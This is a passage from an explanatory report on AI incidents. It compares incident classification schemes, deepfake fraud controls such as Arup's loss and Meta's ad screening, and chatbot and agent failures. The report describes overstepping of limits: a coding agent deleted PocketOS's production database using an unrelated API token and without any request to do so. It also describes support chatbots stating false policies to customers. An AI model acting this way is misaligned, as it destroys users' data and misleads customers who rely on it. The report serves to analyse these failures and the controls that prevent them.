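Hadan and colleagues' scheme gives at least two causes. The scammers' abuse of AI tools is a human cause. "Major media platforms' lack of AI policy" is an organisational cause, and the researchers' examples of it include deepfake scams on social media. A coder could also add "over-trusting AI", which the researchers applied to someone who believed AI-generated content even though it was marked as satire. That label doesn't fit Ray very well, because he trusted someone he thought was Elton John and may not have known that AI was involved.

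Jiao and colleagues would classify the primary failure mode in Ray's case as malicious use, though the case falls outside their sample because Ray is an adult. They gave that label to a similar case from 2023, in which pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. They noted that the app had no restriction on depicting identifiable minors, but did not count this. Under the same rule, the platform that carried the fake Elton John would not count either.

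So the same $20,000 loss counts as one case of malicious use in both Li and colleagues' and Jiao and colleagues' totals, but counts equally towards organisational and human causes in Hadan and colleagues' totals.

None of the schemes has an obvious place for the card companies. The man was able to open several cards and run up $20,000 in charges without anyone calling him. Even if the news story explains why, a coder would struggle to record the reason. Hadan and colleagues have a label for missing fail-safe measures, but it covers measures against an AI system's malfunctions, and this system didn't malfunction.

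### Why the totals disagree

The table gives each study's most common cause and the share of incidents in which the researchers found fault with the system itself. The percentages for Hoffmann, Li and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues are calculated from their counts.

| Study | Incidents | Causes per incident | Most common cause | System at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200, all kinds of AI | several | AI failure, 45% | 45% |
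| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI | all that apply | harmful or improper use, 60% | 24% |
| Hadan and colleagues | 202, privacy and ethics | several | organisational, 58% | 12% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331, children | one | human, organisational and deployment, 59% | 15% |

Differences between the samples explain much of the spread. The AI Incident Database contains dozens of incidents with driver-assistance systems and at least eleven wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, which are naturally described as system failures. A sample limited to generative AI contains none of these cases and many fakes. Every sample also has the selection bias of the collections it comes from.

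The reported percentages also depend on how many causes coders record per incident. Suppose a sample contains ten deepfake scams, each with a malicious user and a platform that had no policy on fakes. If coders record every cause, malicious use and weak platform policy both appear in 100 percent of cases. If they record only the cause closest to the harm, malicious use may still appear in 100 percent, but platform policy drops to zero. Li and colleagues discuss a real example, court filings that cite cases invented by a chatbot. They record both the hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check it, and they argue that the harm required both.

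Studies differ on whether a missing safeguard counts as a cause. Unlike a fake video, which a journalist can describe, a check that nobody carried out leaves no trace. A coder can record it only by deciding that somebody ought to have carried it out. Hadan and colleagues make that judgment. Li and colleagues record a guardrail when it fails or creates a new problem, which is different from recording that a product never had one. Jiao and colleagues mention missing safeguards in their worked cases but don't count them when something else is closer to the harm. They have a label for inadequate oversight, but it accounts for at most eight of their 779 incidents, since the other three labels in its family account for 771.

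A missing check usually comes in the middle of a chain of events, so a rule that selects the last event will nearly always miss it. Eight out of 1,331 is therefore not good evidence that oversight of children's AI is nearly always adequate. Hadan and colleagues' approach has the opposite weakness, because almost any harm would have been less likely with one more rule or check, and coders who look for missing safeguards will find them in almost every case. Their approach is still more useful for deciding what to fix, but its percentages depend heavily on what the coders think organisations ought to do.

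The schemes also use similar terms for different causes. Li and colleagues use "failure to comply with contextual norms" for a fault in how a model was developed, such as producing gibberish, while Jiao and colleagues use "violation of contextual norms" for a fault in how people deploy AI. Some of the 398 incidents in Jiao and colleagues' category could reasonably go in the technical family instead, such as a chatbot discussing unsuitable topics with a 13-year-old. Moving all 398 would raise the technical family's share from 15 to 45 percent, matching Hoffmann's figure, but that would be too many, because 138 of them concern the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, and many of those models probably did what a user asked.

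### How far two coders agree

Inter-rater agreement measures how often people working independently give an incident the same label, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because two coders who both guess "malicious use" most of the time will often agree, even if they have learned nothing about the incidents.

Jiao and colleagues measure agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. Suppose two people code 150 incidents and chance alone would make them disagree on 120. If they disagree on 40, alpha is 1 − 40/120, or 0.67.

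Jiao and colleagues report that value for failure modes, although the 120 and the 40 are invented. They tested agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents before the coders had discussed their differences. Agreement on the type of harm was somewhat better, at 0.73. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. Agreement on failure modes is at the very bottom of the tentative range, and Jiao and colleagues call every finding that depends on failure modes provisional. The coders later settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair might have made different decisions.

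The coders had most trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of rules and regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Both confusions are between categories in the same family, so the total of 779 is probably more reliable than the 398 or the 227 (the incidents labeled "governance") within it.

Even the grouping into families is not fully reliable. Of the sample's 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, 138 have a violation of contextual norms as their primary failure mode, 100 have malicious use and 78 have a breach of rules. Some of these incidents surely differ enough to justify different labels. But all three labels apply when somebody makes a fake nude picture of a child, and the choice between them can move the incident from one family to another.

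High agreement would not prove that the labels are correct either, because two coders who read the same incomplete news story can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues and Hadan and colleagues also had two people code incidents and discuss their differences, but neither team reports how often the coders initially disagreed. Their numbers may look more reliable than Jiao and colleagues' only because readers can't see the uncertainty.

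### Who responds afterwards

Companies could settle some of these doubts by explaining what went wrong, but they rarely do in the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents, of which 48 had at least one report that the database's editors had tagged as a response. Of the 163 reports tagged this way, only five were official, proactive statements from the developer or deployer, which is what the editors had originally wanted. None of the five had enough technical detail for others to learn from.

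The study found no sign that incidents drew more responses when the responsible organisation was known. Incidents in which one known organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or the deployer made up 9 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with responses. Four fifths of these anonymous incidents involved deepfakes.

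The responses to anonymous deepfakes came from victims, parents, schools and lawmakers rather than the people responsible. When fake nude pictures of pupils reportedly circulated at a high school in New Jersey, the police had no images to work from, yet the incident drew 21 tagged responses and helped to prompt proposals for new laws. Richards and colleagues suggest that people pushed for legislation because they had nobody to hold to account. They also note that the debate focused on the perpetrators and largely overlooked the social media companies that let them stay anonymous. The Elton John case may fit this pattern, since a coder can blame the unknown scammers without considering the platform.

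These findings rest on 48 incidents, and a few controversial ones supply many of the responses. Responses are very rare if only an explanation from the responsible company counts, but common if a denial or a lawsuit also counts. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for responses of any kind, by anyone, in 9,705 entries from three collections. It could classify 6,893 of them, and more than three quarters of those included a lawsuit, a restriction, a payment, a denial or something similar. The study recorded what one news article per entry reported, and did not check whether anyone kept a promise or whether a measure worked.

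### What holds under every scheme

In each of the four studies, the system itself went wrong in fewer than half of the incidents. The highest figure, Hoffmann's 45 percent, includes biased output as well as errors. A more accurate model would therefore not prevent most of the recorded harm. Developers can prevent some of that harm without improving accuracy. For example, an image generator that refuses to undress real people would prevent many cases that the researchers coded as malicious use.

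Every classification scheme treats deepfake fraud as intentional harm, and the victims are usually people who never used the AI system. The schemes differ only on whether the platform, or anyone else who could have stopped the scam, counts as a cause. A finding of malicious use therefore gives very little information about whether the controls were adequate.

There is less evidence on overtrust and product design. Li and colleagues found 23 incidents of improper use (5 percent of their sample), in which somebody relied on AI for professional work without properly reviewing the output. Jiao and colleagues' combined label for overreliance and humanlike design covers 11 percent of their sample. Even among their 409 incidents of psychological harm, it is the primary failure mode in only 49, while violations of contextual norms account for 117. Both causes recur, but neither is the most common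 in any of the counts. The counts may well be too low because the collections tend to miss dependence on a chatbot, but better evidence is needed to support a higher number.

The researchers are also careful about claiming causation. Li and colleagues wrote in their preprint that most incidents "are caused by use-related issues", but in the published version they changed this to "associated with use-related failures" and called their analysis "strictly correlative". Jiao and colleagues likewise say that their pairings of failures and harms show association, not a causal mechanism. For example, labeling the Elton John video as malicious use describes what happened to Ray but doesn't show which change would have prevented his $20,000 loss.

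## Fraud: impersonation and missing identity checks

Several people have a chance to stop a scam like the fake Elton John video, and dividing the fraud into stages makes them easier to identify. Long before criminals could copy a voice with AI, they sent emails in the boss's name and phoned grandparents pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. AI makes the impersonation more convincing. It also lets scammers quickly produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. But the victim still has to send money, so some of the most useful checks have nothing to do with AI.

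### Five stages and the checks at each

| Stage | What the criminal does | Checks that could stop it | Who can run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining credibility | Borrows the face, voice or name of someone the victim trusts | Limits on imitating real people without their consent | Developers of image and voice tools |
| Contact | Reaches the victim through an advert, a message or a call | Verifying advertisers, screening adverts, removing fake accounts | Online platforms, phone companies |
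| Request | Asks for money, often urgently or in confidence | Calling the supposed person back on a number already on file | The victim, the victim's employer |
| Payment | Gets the victim to send it | A second approver, a match between the payee's name and the account, a warning, a delay | Employers, banks |
| Movement of money | Passes the money on through other accounts | Identity checks on new accounts, freezing and recalling funds | Receiving banks, police |

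A call-back works however convincing the fake email or video is, because an employee who rings the finance director on a number from the company directory will normally reach the real one. Asking staff to look for odd lip movements is a much weaker defence, because it stops working when the software improves. Limits on cloning tools are also weak by themselves, since a criminal can switch to one without them.

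Criminals also use deepfakes to get past identity checks when they open accounts, according to a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, wrote the foreword. If the deepfake works, the criminal has an account that can receive money from fraud.

### The video call at Arup

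Arup is an engineering and design company with more than 18,000 staff (Fortune, 2024). In January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He at first suspected a phishing email, according to the police account in HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024). He put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

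An employee joined a call on which everyone else was a deepfake. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts in Hong Kong. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with his firm's headquarters, Dezeen reported.

Baron Chan, an acting senior police superintendent, said the criminals had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). They had recorded the deepfakes in advance, and the fake colleagues had no dialogue with the employee. An unexpected question might therefore have exposed them, although it would not expose a fake that can answer in real time.

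The police had made no arrests when they described the case that February. They also withheld the firm's name, which the Financial Times revealed in May, as Business Insider India noted. The AI Incident Database files the case as Incident 634, with 30 reports, including WION's *Hong Kong firm loses over $25mn after employee’s video call with deepfake* (2024). Many of the 30 probably repeat the same police briefing, so the case may not be far better documented than the Elton John case, which rests on a single news story.

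Arup said that "none of our internal systems were compromised". The criminals didn't need to break in because they had persuaded someone who could already make payments. Contact with headquarters later exposed the fraud, and would almost certainly have done so before the first transfer. The firm and the banks could also have questioned any of the 15 transfers.

None of these accounts describes Arup's approval rules, so it is unclear whether the firm had no rule requiring a call-back or a second approver, or had one that the employee could bypass. The controls seem to have been weak, since one deceived employee was able to send HK$200 million.

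### Famous faces in advertisements

Scams that use a public figure's likeness target many strangers at once. In 2025, deepfake videos styled as news segments showed the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, promoting trading platforms. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage IT, reports that viewers, particularly older ones, trusted the adverts and lost savings. Atherton lists similar alleged fakes of Fabio Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, and Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister.

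In the investment scams that the FBI describes, the victim first sees an advert. The scammers then move the conversation to a messaging app, where supposed experts recommend a trading site that the scammers control. The site displays invented profits, and the victim pays in more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, and then disappear.

Medical scams can be much simpler, with just a doctor's face and a product to buy. In January 2026 Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, warned about apparently AI-generated videos of clinicians endorsing weight-loss patches. Each buyer may lose only a little money, but Atherton notes that a fake endorsement can also affect people's choices about their care. Someone who buys a bogus remedy for high blood pressure could be in danger if they stop taking medicine that works.

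A call-back is little use against these adverts because few people can contact Mark Carney to ask about a trading platform, whereas Arup's employee could contact headquarters. Checking the name on the account doesn't help much either, because the victim is paying the company they meant to pay. The platform that sells the advertising space has a better chance of stopping the scam, and can do so before anyone loses money.

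### How Meta screens its advertisers

The most detailed evidence on screening concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, because journalists obtained its internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects their articles from November and December 2025. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. A narrower estimate put revenue from adverts with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 percent figure "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected one. Neither estimate separates adverts that use deepfakes from the rest.

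According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95 percent or more. It charged other suspicious advertisers a higher price. If the software's estimates were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with a score of 90 percent were fraudsters, and all ten could keep advertising if they paid extra. Stone said the higher price was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

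In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that together would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or roughly $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta's rules had gaps as well. When Singapore police sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23 percent broke its policies. In April 2025, staff found $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency adverts from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and one staff member wrote that current policies "would not flag this account!" Stone said that Meta removed the adverts for other reasons.

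Horwitz also tested the system. He openly told advertising agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules, then used them to buy adverts asking people if they wanted to earn 10 percent a week. The adverts reached more than 20,000 users. Meta's own AI tool offered him ten new versions, which he turned down, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" This small test by one reporter shows that a platform's AI can make a scam more persuasive without any deepfake.

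Some evidence suggests that stricter screening works. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team at Meta reduced scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 percent of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The timing suggests that enforcement made a large difference, though the fall and rise could have other causes.

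Identity checks on all advertisers also seem to help. In Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires such checks, Meta's tests found that they immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29 percent. Taiwan's government reports falls over a year of 96 percent for investment scams and 94 percent for impersonation, but it had also built its own scanning system and a complaints portal. Some of the harm moves to other countries, because Meta's software showed the blocked adverts more often there, as Meta acknowledged in a document.

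Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent. Reuters reports that Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law requires it. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. The fall is encouraging, but people may also report less if they think nobody will act. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scam messages.

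### What the official loss figures count

| Source | Losses reported for 2025 | Change on 2024 | Separate figure for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $20.9 billion, internet crime | up 26% | $893 million |
| FTC | about $16 billion, fraud of all types | up about 25% | none in the total |
| UK Finance | £1.28 billion, payment fraud | up 4% | none |

The two American totals should not be added, because some losses probably appear in both. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, includes reports from other government agencies in its database. Both totals are also too low, since reported losses are just a fraction of actual ones, an FTC official said, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

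Only the FBI gives a figure for AI, and 2025 is the first year it has done so, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The $893 million comes from 22,364 complaints and is about 4 percent of all reported losses. The figure depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved, which would make the figure too low. It could also include cases in which AI was only part of the sales pitch, such as a trading robot that never existed.

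Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71 percent, of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. Businesses reported only about $30 million in AI-related losses to business email compromise, the category that covers fake bosses and suppliers. Their total losses to business email compromise, with or without AI, were about $3 billion. A single loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled the $30 million, so Arup is a poor guide to what a typical company loses.

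The other official figures can't show whether AI is driving the increase. Losses to imposter scams in the FTC's data nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, to $3.5 billion, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. The category covers scammers who pose as a bank, a business or the government, and many of them can do this without AI, using only a phone and a script.

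The share of scams that start online depends on whether one counts cases or money. UK Finance found that 66 percent of the British cases it could analyse in 2025 started online, but they accounted for only 32 percent of the money lost, because many were small purchase scams. Reuters reports that a British regulator found Meta's products were involved in 54 percent of payment scam losses in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with UK Finance's data for that year, in which all online sources together accounted for 30 percent of losses and 76 percent of cases. The 54 percent figure makes more sense as a share of cases.

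### Deception is different from overtrust

ISACA's review of 2025 blames the year's biggest AI failures on "weak controls, unclear ownership and misplaced trust". Misplaced trust covers two different mistakes. One is overtrust, where people know they are relying on a machine but rely on it too much. ISACA's examples include police who treated a facial recognition match as proof and arrested innocent people. The other mistake is trusting a fake because it seems to be a real person. The people who believed the Carney videos, the man who believed the fake Elton John, and the employee at Arup all made this mistake.

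The two mistakes need different remedies. A warning that AI systems are often wrong could have helped the police officers, but it would have done little for Arup's employee, who did not know he was dealing with an AI system. He needed a way to confirm who was giving the instruction. Calling his case overtrust would also make him sound careless about technology, when he had been suspicious of the first message and changed his mind after seeing what looked like good evidence.

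A harder case is a victim who uses AI to check a message. Suppose a woman gets a text from a scammer posing as her daughter, who claims to have a new number and to need £2,000 for rent. She pastes the text into a chatbot and asks if it is real. The chatbot answers that it looks genuine, and she pays. The scammer deceived her about who was writing, but she also relied on the chatbot to identify the sender, which it couldn't do from the words alone. Her case therefore involves both deception and overtrust. This would be true even if the scammer had written the message without AI.

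However, a wrong answer doesn't by itself prove that she trusted the chatbot too much. If she had used a scam checker with an excellent record on such messages, relying on it might have been reasonable, and she would have been unlucky. The answer also suggests poor product design, since the chatbot could have told her to ring her daughter's old number.

Organisations can also overtrust software, as the woman with the chatbot did. If a bank relies on software to decide whether a new customer's selfie shows a live person, and a deepfake gets through, the bank may have overtrusted the software. Anyone who later sends money to that account has still only trusted someone they believed was a real person.

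### The criminal and the missing check

Stone described the growth in scams as "driven by persistent criminals". Many people would go further and say that the criminal is the cause of a fraud and the missing check only a circumstance. If a burglar climbs in through an open window, most of us blame the burglar and would find it odd to call the window a cause.

This is right about blame, but a missing check can also be a cause, as in the fake Brad Pitt case. The loss at Arup required both the criminals and a process that let one deceived employee send HK$200 million, so both were causes by the but-for test. Criminals approach many companies, and the companies' checks help determine which of them lose money. A company can change its own checks more easily than it can reduce the number of criminals.

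The objection raises a real problem, because one can always imagine another check. A missing check should count as a contributing cause only if it would probably have prevented or reduced the loss and somebody had good reason to have it in place. A call-back at Arup meets the first condition, because contact with headquarters did reveal the fraud. It probably meets the second as well, because impersonation of bosses was a familiar problem by 2024. UK Finance had counted 461 cases of "CEO fraud" in Britain in 2021 alone. But a video call full of fake colleagues was still new, and Hong Kong Free Press described the case as one of the city's first of its kind.

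The case against a platform can be stronger than the case against the owner of an open window, who usually doesn't know that a burglar is outside. If Reuters' account is accurate, Meta's software had identified certain advertisers as likely fraudsters, and Meta continued to sell them advertising, at a higher price. It is hard to describe those sales as merely a circumstance of the fraud.

### Whether the checks reduce losses

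Payee confirmation compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. It should help when a criminal diverts a payment meant for somebody else, but do little when the victim intends to pay a company that is fraudulent. British losses fit this pattern. According to UK Finance, losses from diverted payments, which include fake bosses, fake bank staff and altered invoices, fell from about £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. Losses from fraudulent sellers, investments, romances and advance fees rose from about £200 million to £437 million.

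This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't come from a controlled test. Banks also added warnings and ran advertising campaigns in those years, and UK Finance thinks both probably helped to reduce impersonation of banks and the police. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims, which gives them another reason to stop payments. Some criminals may have switched to scams that the checks don't catch. Even if the checks reduced one type of fraud, total losses from payments that victims authorised rose by 37 percent between 2020 and 2025. UK Finance also has an interest in the argument, because it wants technology companies to pay for more of the prevention.

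The evidence on call-back rules comes mostly from individual cases. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of an earlier fraud, and it asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They were false, and the sending bank recalled the money. British losses to CEO fraud fell from £11.9 million to £5.6 million in 2025, even as deepfakes became easier to make. But UK Finance doesn't record which companies had a call-back rule, and one loss like Arup's, at about £20 million, would have more than reversed the fall.

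The evidence for payment delays is indirect. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 incidents and succeeded with $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 percent. Stolen money can often still be frozen for a while after a transfer, so a delay before it leaves the sending bank would give victims more time to discover the fraud. However, these incidents aren't typical. They account for less than 6 percent of the losses reported to the FBI, and they probably include many that victims reported unusually quickly.

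A pause helps only if something happens during it to change the victim's mind. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, bank branch staff who suspect a scam can call the police. UK Finance says the scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025. But only about 1 percent of the fraudulent payments that victims authorised that year went through a branch. Mobile banking, where there is no cashier to notice the scam, accounted for 79 percent.

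Victims of investment scams may need someone else to tell them that they are being defrauded. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78 percent of them had not realised that it was a scam. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved these victims $226 million, assuming they would otherwise have kept paying. Reported losses to this kind of fraud were $7.2 billion that year.

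## Commerce: chatbots and agents given authority without limits

Arup lost its money to criminals, but businesses also harm themselves and their customers with AI systems they deploy, without any criminal involved. The control failure in these cases is that the business doesn't limit what the system may promise on its behalf or change.

A new employee usually can't approve a large refund alone and doesn't get a key to the server room. An AI system has comparable limits only if somebody builds them. Narrow permissions restrict the system to what its task requires, and a confirmation step requires a person to approve any irreversible action. A separate backup preserves data if the original is deleted, and a way to reach a human gives customers someone who can correct mistakes.

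### The bereavement fare at Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. According to a screenshot quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The answer also linked to Air Canada's bereavement travel page, which ruled out claims after the trip.

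Moffatt phoned the airline the same day, and a representative said each flight would cost about C$380 at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that the representative said anything about claiming that rate afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket out for C$794.98 and later a ticket home for C$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before the return flight. In February 2023 another representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still didn't pay the refund. The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

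Moffatt took the C$880 claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, and relied on its contract terms without providing a copy.

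Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. He found all five more likely than not:

- **Duty of care:** Air Canada owed one to Moffatt because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- **A misleading statement:** the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.
- **Negligence:** the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
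- **Reasonable reliance:** a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another.
- **Damage:** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

He worked out that the two flights should have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges, and awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but the decision uses C$1,630.36, so the award looks ten dollars too low.)

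The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier law had dealt with companies' liability for tools they had programmed in advance. Business Law Today notes that the decision did not come from a court. It is still better evidence of what happened than most entries in the incident collections, because a neutral adjudicator heard both sides and read the documents.

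The decision doesn't establish why the chatbot was wrong, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. In *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), the head of a security company lists the case among AI "hallucinations". But the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answer could have come from a script that an employee wrote and nobody corrected.

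Air Canada let the chatbot state refund terms that apparently nobody had compared with the policy page. If the chatbot had been limited to answering refund questions with a link to that page, Moffatt would probably have seen the real rule. Moffatt could also reach a human, but that didn't help. The first representative may not have known what the chatbot had promised, and the later one agreed that its words were misleading but didn't put things right. A human fallback works as a control only if that person can see the mistake and has the authority to fix it.

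### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, noticed that they were being logged out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI system. The email said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, but Cursor had no such policy.

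Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised on Reddit and said that customers could use several machines. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reprints part of a report from The Register, a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections apparently caused the logouts. The support system had therefore presented a product fault as company policy. Its reply may have delayed the repair, since customers who believe that a fault is deliberate have less reason to keep reporting it.

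The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records that the episode reportedly led to cancelled subscriptions, but gives no number. Truell said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue.

The model invented a policy, and nothing stopped it from emailing that policy straight to customers under a human name. Anysphere responded by labelling AI replies. That was worth doing, because a customer who gets an email from Sam has even less reason to doubt it than Moffatt had to doubt a chatbot, but a labelled email can still contain an invented policy.

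A stronger limit would hold back any reply that states a rule about accounts, prices or refunds unless the rule appears in the company's written terms. The check has to apply to the reply because sending customers' policy questions to a person would probably have missed this case, where the customer was reporting a technical problem.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only after somebody acts on it, whereas an AI agent can use tools to act by itself. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses (Incident 1469 in the AI Incident Database).

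Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave the first account. Crane founded PocketOS. He was using Cursor's coding agent with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, and the company Railway hosted his data. By his account, the deletion happened like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for testing.
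2. Some login details didn't match. To fix this, the agent set out to delete a Railway "volume", which is a storage disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses.
4. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on.
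5. The backups that Crane could see disappeared too. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

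A few days later, Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggested, although the weekend was still lost.

The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane says that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Both can be true, because PocketOS had no recent backup that it could use without Railway's help, while Railway had one that Crane apparently didn't know about.

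They also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab says that customers could already create tokens for one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the token-creation page didn't make the right choice obvious. But most of the narrower tokens he describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do. PocketOS needed its token to manage web addresses for its services. If those services included the live one, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete production data. Crane is wrong that Railway had no limits on tokens, but Railway may not have offered the limit PocketOS needed.

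### What the agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he treats its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the instructions it had broken.

The agent's explanation, given afterwards to a user who wanted to know what went wrong, is weak evidence of why it acted. Ezell and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match the reasoning behind its actions, and an explanation written afterwards deserves at least as much caution. The logged command is better evidence because it shows what the agent did, whatever the reason.

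The rule quoted in the reply forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule doesn't literally cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. Any sensible reader would extend it to that case, but whoever writes an instruction has to anticipate the danger, and the model then has to follow the instruction. Crane makes the second point when he calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

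Ezell and colleagues distinguish an agent's "cognitive errors" from "contextual factors" such as access to more tools than the task needs. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how a system handles a task, and the term doesn't assume that the system thinks like a person. At PocketOS, the agent's cognitive error was taking a drastic step that nobody had requested, apparently on a false assumption about what it would affect. The contextual factors were the powerful token and a command that took effect immediately.

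The second factor was avoidable, because Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. A program that sent the same command through the API had no such period. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Had that delay been in place, Crane could have reversed the agent's mistake that afternoon.

### The Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club

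Two months earlier, a different coding agent had deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and related subjects (Incident 1424). Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline in his newsletter, alexeyondata, under the title *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Unlike Crane, he mostly blamed himself.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists everything it manages. He wanted to add a new website to the setup that already ran his courses. The agent advised him to keep the two separate. He refused because sharing the setup would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

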